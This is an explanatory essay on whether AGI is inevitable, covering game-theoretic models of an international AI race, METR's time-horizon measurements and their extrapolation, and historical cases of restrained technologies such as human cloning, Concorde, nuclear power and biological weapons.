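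People who favour racing think A − B is enormous and permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which argues against this view, quotes another advocate who says that a country that loses cannot build its own system in retaliation once the missiles are in the air, and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If they are right, the lone racer's prize is far above 5 and a promise to hold back is worthless.

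Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the premises used to justify a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are reasons not to race. They assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing the race would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

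A state that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built, since a system able to defeat every army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very sudden jump in capability could give a state a decisive lead, because rivals could match a gradual rise, and that such a jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeyed orders would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

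Copying also makes winning the race less valuable, because a lead doesn't last if rivals can easily steal the technology. Spies passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and a rival that stole the file containing a trained model could close much of the gap cheaply. However, a rival has more reason to attack if theft is impossible.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will, as in the game with a prize of 3. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

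This argument works well against anyone who claims that the winner will dominate the world, but less well against someone who expects AGI to bring a large but ordinary lead in wealth and weapons, which nobody would start a war over. On that view A − B is smaller, but so is c, so the countries may still be in a prisoner's dilemma with less at stake. A shared danger also makes restraint rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational state builds ASI despite the danger. If the United States saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not, it would go ahead.

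Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the danger has to be. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their preprint has had no peer review. They suppose that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and measure its cost, C, in units of the benefit from winning safely. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends closely on capability, their formulas give the following results:

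- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do.
- If C is above about 8.9, each holds back even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. When one country is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to catch up.

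Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, polls and the international safety summits that began in 2023. These show that people worry about AI, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

They also claim that certainty that ASI is possible encourages racing, which would matter a great deal for a belief in inevitability. But one country always wins in their formulas, so the formulas can't represent doubts about whether anyone can build ASI. What they call technological uncertainty is only how far the outcome depends on luck rather than on a lead or a willingness to cut corners. The formulas sensibly imply that when luck matters more, countries gain less by cutting corners and so have less reason to race.

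### Models in which somebody always builds it

Both of these studies build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how many precautions competing teams would take. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

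If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team settles on

s = μ / (en)

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, it falls to zero.

Information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

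This is a good reason to fear a race, but it can't support step 4, because no team in the model can stop. A team that chooses full safety still builds its AI if it wins. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, and list this among the assumptions that later work could relax. Even the "moratorium" in Roussel and colleagues' model ends with one country developing ASI safely. Because these models assume that somebody will build AGI, they can't be used as evidence for that claim.

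### Can each side see the other stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are advancing a technology and can each stop permanently. Each step forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, while using the technology they already have is safe. Beyond some point, the risk of disaster from a further step exceeds the percentage by which that step would raise profits, so each firm prefers to stop if its rival does.

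If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes past the point where each would want to stop if the other did. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will want to stop too. The firms need no treaty to stop, although competition may still push them further than a monopolist would go.

This result is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops keeps losing ground, and remains exposed to disaster, until its rival notices. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, with time measured in years, disaster would strike within about a year on average. Such racing can then sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a less dangerous technology, a shorter delay could sustain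 the race.

They then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race to ruin. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In their example, each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational. A joint stop on an agreed date can work if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. It fails if the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, but stopping becomes possible again if the news arrives faster than that.

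A government that declares AGI inevitable gives its rivals a reason to think it will never stop pursuing the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that races because it expects its rival to race may therefore be causing the behaviour it fears.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers don't show which game they are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer an enforced pause to a race.

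Verification can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with a prize of 5, if inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other country to resume racing, both countries end up with 2. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3d on average, which is less than the 4 from compliance if d is above one third. If winning alone were worth 20, inspectors would have to catch more than eight cheats in nine. The case for racing is therefore strongest when the prize is huge and cheating is hard to detect.

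The threat of resuming the race also needs time to work. Abraham and colleagues study a version with many rounds, in which countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development earns more in the meantime than mutual racing does. If both sides think AGI is only a round or two away, a country that cheats has little to lose from later punishment.

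Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Katzke and Futerman add that arms inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing secrets that would help an attacker. Doing both is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses are clearly distinguishable and the economy does not depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that foreign intelligence could spot. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

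AGI fits these conditions less well. A system that could do almost any cognitive task could keep a supermarket's accounts and plan an army's operations. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that arms control could work for AI in general. A workable agreement would probably have to limit the largest training projects before anyone had AGI. They acknowledge that even this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

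### Payoffs that nobody has measured

These models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but nobody has measured the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* advises readers to rely only on how the payoffs are ranked. The ranking is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but how much trust a country needs depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The required chance that a rival will show restraint is two-thirds in one invented table and only one in nine in another. These games also can't show that a race would succeed, since two countries could race for decades and never reach AGI.

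Experiments can at least test how people behave when the payoffs are fixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk of as much as 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. This suggests that people may race even when the risk is not worth taking. But each volunteer's risk was private, so the experiment did not test whether a shared danger leads to restraint. Volunteers are also a poor guide to governments, which have ministries, elections and intelligence services.

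Most of these games also offer only two choices. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a third, in which the United States makes itself resilient and prepares to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. In the opening game, such preparation raises the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the trust a country needs to hold back falls from two thirds to one half. If it rises to 2, holding back is never worse than racing, even for a government certain that its rival will race. If a lone racer's prize is 5, however, each country would still gain by racing whenever it thought the other might hold back, despite the same preparation.

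## How far measured trends can be extrapolated

The models of rivalry mostly assume that somebody can build AGI. People who believe this usually point to measured progress, especially METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which some have called "the most important chart in the world". The chart is the best single source of data on the first three of the four steps: that capability has risen, that it will keep rising, and that a large enough rise would amount to AGI.

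### How METR measures a time horizon

METR sets people and AI systems the same tasks and times the people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, mostly by professionals with several years' experience, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task.

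Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, so METR fits a falling curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. A system with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

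The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also averages very uneven results. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
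| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's. In January METR (2026) recalculated the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 using 228 tasks. In March METR (2026) explained a correction to its statistics that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Only the last figure in the table includes this correction.

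### How fast the horizon is growing

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated in January that the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days since 2024, so the estimate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Press accounts such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give a round figure of four months.

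These rates are based on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from one hour to four in 2025, a range in which the original set had only 14 tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

These problems affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change if the percentage error grew with the length of the task. For example,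 METR might have given its hardest tasks to its fastest professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so some of the fast growth since then may have come from passing through this easier range. That can't explain all of it, because the horizon rose from one hour to 12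 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which is about three and a half doublings in a year, or one every hundred days.

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. None took longer than 30 hours, so a few results could change the best model's score a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. In May 2026 METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

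In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

A second measure is an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, which is close to the same rate, so by this measure progress among released models is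 fast but has not sped up again.

AI progress may have accelerated inside Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks studying unpublished data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it is very unsure of that figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, which is how someone could read the released models alone. Outsiders can't check this, because before the report came out Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR adds that its comparison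 period may have been unusually slow, and that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to it partly because a new employee often takes about that long to become useful, so a system with a month-long horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a new employee does. Starting from 16 hours, the edge of reliable measurement, the horizon has to grow about 10.4 times:

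log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

The time this takes depends on the rate:

- at 89 days per doubling, about 10 months
- at four months per doubling, about 14 months
- at 207 days per doubling, about 23 months

If we count from May 2026, when METR posted its warning, the horizon would reach one month in March 2027, mid-2027 or April 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029.

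The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May 2026 was eight hours instead of 16, the month-long horizon would arrive one doubling later, a delay of three to seven months. A doubling time twice as long would double the entire wait.

Requiring higher reliability delays the date more. Setting p to 0.8 in METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, this was little more than an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. If the gap stays that wide, reaching an 80% chance of finishing a month's work will take more than three further doublings, and each of the waits above roughly doubles. But some of the gap comes from the fitted curve. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve fall more gently. When METR recalculated as though Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every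 task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

An 80% success rate would still be useless for many jobs. One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before anyone would automate it, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. METR's full set has 228 tasks across all lengths.

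### Exponentials, S-curves and infinity

All these dates assume that the doublings continue. Kurzweil's critics expect growth to level off, and the data so far could not show that it will. Let E be the horizon that steady doubling would give on some date. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of K is approximately

E / (1 + E/K)

With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the two compare as follows.

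| Steady doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 15.7 hours |
| 167 hours | 143 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
| 8,000 hours | 889 hours |

At a horizon of 16 hours, the curves differ by less than 2%, which is too little for METR's measurements to detect because their margin of error is about a factor of two in each direction. The ceiling would also barely delay the date when the horizon reaches a month. A forecast could therefore be almost perfect for the next two years and still be wrong about whether the trend leads to AGI.

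METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason is better, since the early part of an S-curve also shows no slowing, and so the absence of slowing is not evidence against a distant ceiling.

Theodore Modis's forecast of internet use proved too low for the United States, even though he knew that the ceiling could not be higher than 100%. Fisher and Severini report that he called his forecast notional and accepted that new data could easily change the curve. AI's time horizon has no known maximum, so a sceptic who estimates its ceiling from present data has less information than Modis had.

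Steady doubling also poses a problem as a route to AGI, because the horizon stays finite however long the doubling continues. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do everything an expert can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon. The METR author calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. But it will persuade only people who already expect AGI, because the horizon doesn't have to become infinite if AGI never arrives.

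The consequences of a small acceleration are very large. Suppose that the next doubling takes 89 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for all of them is

89 + 80.1 + 72.1 + … = 89 / (1 − 0.9) = 890 days

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than two and a half years. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that happens in just under five years, and if each takes 5% more, it never happens. Yet the first three doublings would take 241, 254 and 281 days respectively, and METR's measurements are too rough to tell these apart reliably. The METR author gives a real example. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move the date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

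### Chips and money

The past trend also depended on rapid growth in computing power. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the most impressive models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, doubling every six to ten months. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. If the two kept rising at the same rate, a month-long horizon would need ten times the computing power of a 16-hour one, and a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) would need 125 times as much.

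Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, which reduces this cost. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat and better methods to make up part of the loss, but they don't estimate the net effect. A rough calculation might assume that half of the growth at 89 days per doubling comes from computing power and half from better methods. If computing power then grew at half its former rate, each doubling would take 119 days and the month-long horizon would be 13 months away instead of 10. If it stopped growing altogether, each doubling would take 178 days and the wait would be 20 months. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computing power to test new methods.

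*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forecast, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards its successes. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by moving money from other uses, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a bigger budget.

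The forecast slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. METR also said that it was not confident in the conclusion, and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study.

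Data could still become a constraint. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, cites analysts whose median estimate is that good public training text will run out in 2028, and adds that much expert knowledge was never written down. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage, because a model can generate its own practice attempts. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

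All these calculations also assume that investors will pay for the computing power and that governments will permit the data centres and chip sales.

### From test tasks to jobs

Kwa and colleagues caution that their forecast of a month-long horizon is for software tasks, which is a lower bar than AGI. Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. The METR author reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, so it seems unlikely to pass Wozniak's test.

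A shorter time horizon in one kind of work may not be a permanent barrier. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. A skill that lags by a factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings behind, which is roughly a year and a half if each doubling takes 89 days, or three to four years if each takes 207. A flat trend in some necessary skill would support the sceptics' case much better than a low score would.

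Real work also depends on background knowledge that test tasks leave out. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the AI systems of the time failed it in all 30 attempts.

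METR also scored tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports extrapolating the trend, although software could mark even the messy tasks. METR later found that performance drops substantially when assessors judge a piece of work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

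The November update tested judgement directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to step 2 as well as step 3, because AI would have to choose good experiments, not just run them, to take over AI research.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that new internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. Between June and October 2026, he writes, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than predicted by either an extension of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, using METR's study of Anthropic, places progress several months ahead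 of the same scenario. Naam looks at the length of real tasks that AI completes, whereas the Anthropic study looks at the speed of improvement on well-defined tasks. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the companies.

If both are right, AI is improving very quickly at tasks with checkable answers and more slowly at the rest of the job. That would weaken step 3, since AGI has to do almost all cognitive work, including work that can't be checked automatically. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence that the gap will last, about as weak as METR's 14 tasks were as evidence that it would disappear.

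### How earlier predictions turned out

Sceptics have often cited evidence that didn't hold up. In August 2024 Kannegieter disputed Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, arguing in part that language models can't reason. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI scored 43% and people averaged 84%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Kannegieter's main conclusion has held up better. He wrote that none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable, but that they would take new tools and more time to solve.

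In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* (March 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He listed abilities that AGI would need and existing systems lacked, including applying abstractions reliably to unfamiliar cases, reasoning over them, and keeping track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts. He had drawn up the same list for a 2001 book, and he saw no principled solution to any of the problems on it. He also took the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a sign that making models bigger was no longer working.

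That last sign led Marcus to misjudge the pace of progress. OpenAI released o3 the following month, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was significantly above the long-run trend. Marcus may still have been right that making models larger was bringing smaller returns, because much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before answering. This fits Kurzweil's law, which predicts that new methods will sustain progress as older ones yield less, but a single example is weak support for a law.

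Benchmark scores have risen sharply since. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a version from which Epoch had removed many errors. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in the spring, while the lower of Astra's two scores was 62.7%. The puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, so this result counts against at least the strong form of Marcus's claim that systems can't carry abstractions over to new cases.

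The word "reliable" in Marcus's list is harder to answer. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the ability depends a good deal on the supporting software, and neither benchmark measures how often a model invents facts in ordinary use. His forecast also runs until March 2028, and nothing has refuted it so far unless one accepts the looser definitions of AGI under which Astra already qualifies. Marcus wrote that people would "get there someday", so he disagrees with the believers mainly about when AGI will arrive.

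Forecasters who extended trends have also expected too little progress. If the 207-day trend had continued from o3, the best time horizon in February 2026 would have been about five hours. METR measured 12 hours, or seven with the published tasks excluded. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a clearer miss, in the time horizon for models working without writing out intermediate steps, which is much harder. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters had expected this horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's was around 30 minutes in September 2026.

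## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or built anyway

People might still decide to slow or stop AI, however fast it could improve. Step 4 is the claim that they won't, and the history of other technologies gives some evidence for and against it. Governments and scientists have chosen not to build some things they could have built, and have built others that many of them feared.

A country that gives up a technology may slow it down or limit its spread, but that is far short of preventing it. One builder is enough to create AGI, so preventing it would require everyone able to build it to hold back for as long as they could build it. Few historical cases come close to that.

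### Cloned and gene-edited children

Human cloning comes closest to being a technology that was stopped. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected a human clone to follow. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the technology magazine WIRED routinely presented human cloning as the future and as something everyone should get used to. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that fear of clones was a form of racism. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

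Human cloning is probably feasible. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned two monkeys by much the same method that would be used for humans. But it took 79 embryos transferred into 21 surrogate mothers, and no doctor could defend such a failure rate in women. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries also forbid it. The United States has no federal ban, so law can't fully explain why no one is known to have cloned a human. Few people badly want a clone, infertile couples have other treatments, and a scientist who tried would probably lose their career.

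Thirty years without a cloned child is weak evidence that the restraint will last. If the chance of someone cloning a child were 9.5% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no clone in thirty years. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 10%. At a risk just below that, someone would more likely than not clone a child within the next decade.

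Restraint on heritable gene editing has already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui disclosed the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and three years earlier the organisers of an international summit had called such attempts irresponsible. He needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

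Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, China tightened its criminal law, and no race followed. The restraint may yet weaken, since some American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025. But his breach affected three children and left everyone else able to keep refusing, whereas if a single company secretly built AGI, other countries' restraint would no longer prevent it.

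### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

Supersonic passenger flight worked. Concorde, built by Britain and France, flew paying passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, after a campaign against it over cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. Two years later, American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The Soviet Union's own supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

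No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Its benefits went to a small number of rich travellers, while people under the flight path heard the sonic booms and taxpayers covered the development costs. It also burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet. Airlines therefore had little reason to fight restrictions on supersonic flight, and the case shows how easily people give up a technology that loses money. Even this restraint may end, since in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the US ban on supersonic flight over land.

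Nuclear power was worth much more, yet some countries have still blocked it. They have lost tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives, by burning other fuels instead, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance to 1964, when opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors.

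Limiting the construction of nuclear plants also slowed the technology's progress. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, two doublings would leave the cost at 64% of its starting level and five would leave it at 33%. A country that stops building after the second doubling never gets the cheaper plants, and the high cost then becomes a reason not to build more. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety regulation. This probably overstates the effect of regulation, because high interest rates and poor project management also made plants more expensive.

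Restraint on nuclear power was never worldwide. France built reactors while Italy closed its own and then imported French electricity. Opponents of nuclear power could still count each cancelled plant as a gain, because they thought two plants were about twice as dangerous as one. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as partial as that on nuclear power would be inadequate.

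### A treaty that one side broke

States had much stronger reasons to want biological weapons. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all developed them by the 1960s. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and germs were hard to control on a battlefield. In 1972 governments agreed a treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors to check compliance.

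The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme. It hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

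Nobody could check compliance with the treaty, and for nearly twenty years it restrained only one of the two superpowers. The Soviet scientists were wrong to suspect the Americans, but without inspections they couldn't easily find that out. The treaty still had some value. Most countries never built such weapons, and no state has used them in a major war since 1945. But preventing AGI would require stopping a rich and determined government from working in secret, and the treaty failed to do that.

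A laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, so it is easier to hide than the data centres of a large AI project. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes restraining AI development by having governments track the production of AI chips and allow large clusters of them only in monitored buildings. It also proposes restricting research that makes AI more capable or lets developers spread training across many sites. The research restrictions would be the hardest to enforce, because researchers can work on ideas almost anywhere.

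### The bomb and the countries that did without it

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a technology that nobody could stop. Physicists discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and several scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a weapon first. Leo Szilard tried to slow German work by persuading colleagues to withhold their results. He also drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. The resulting Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

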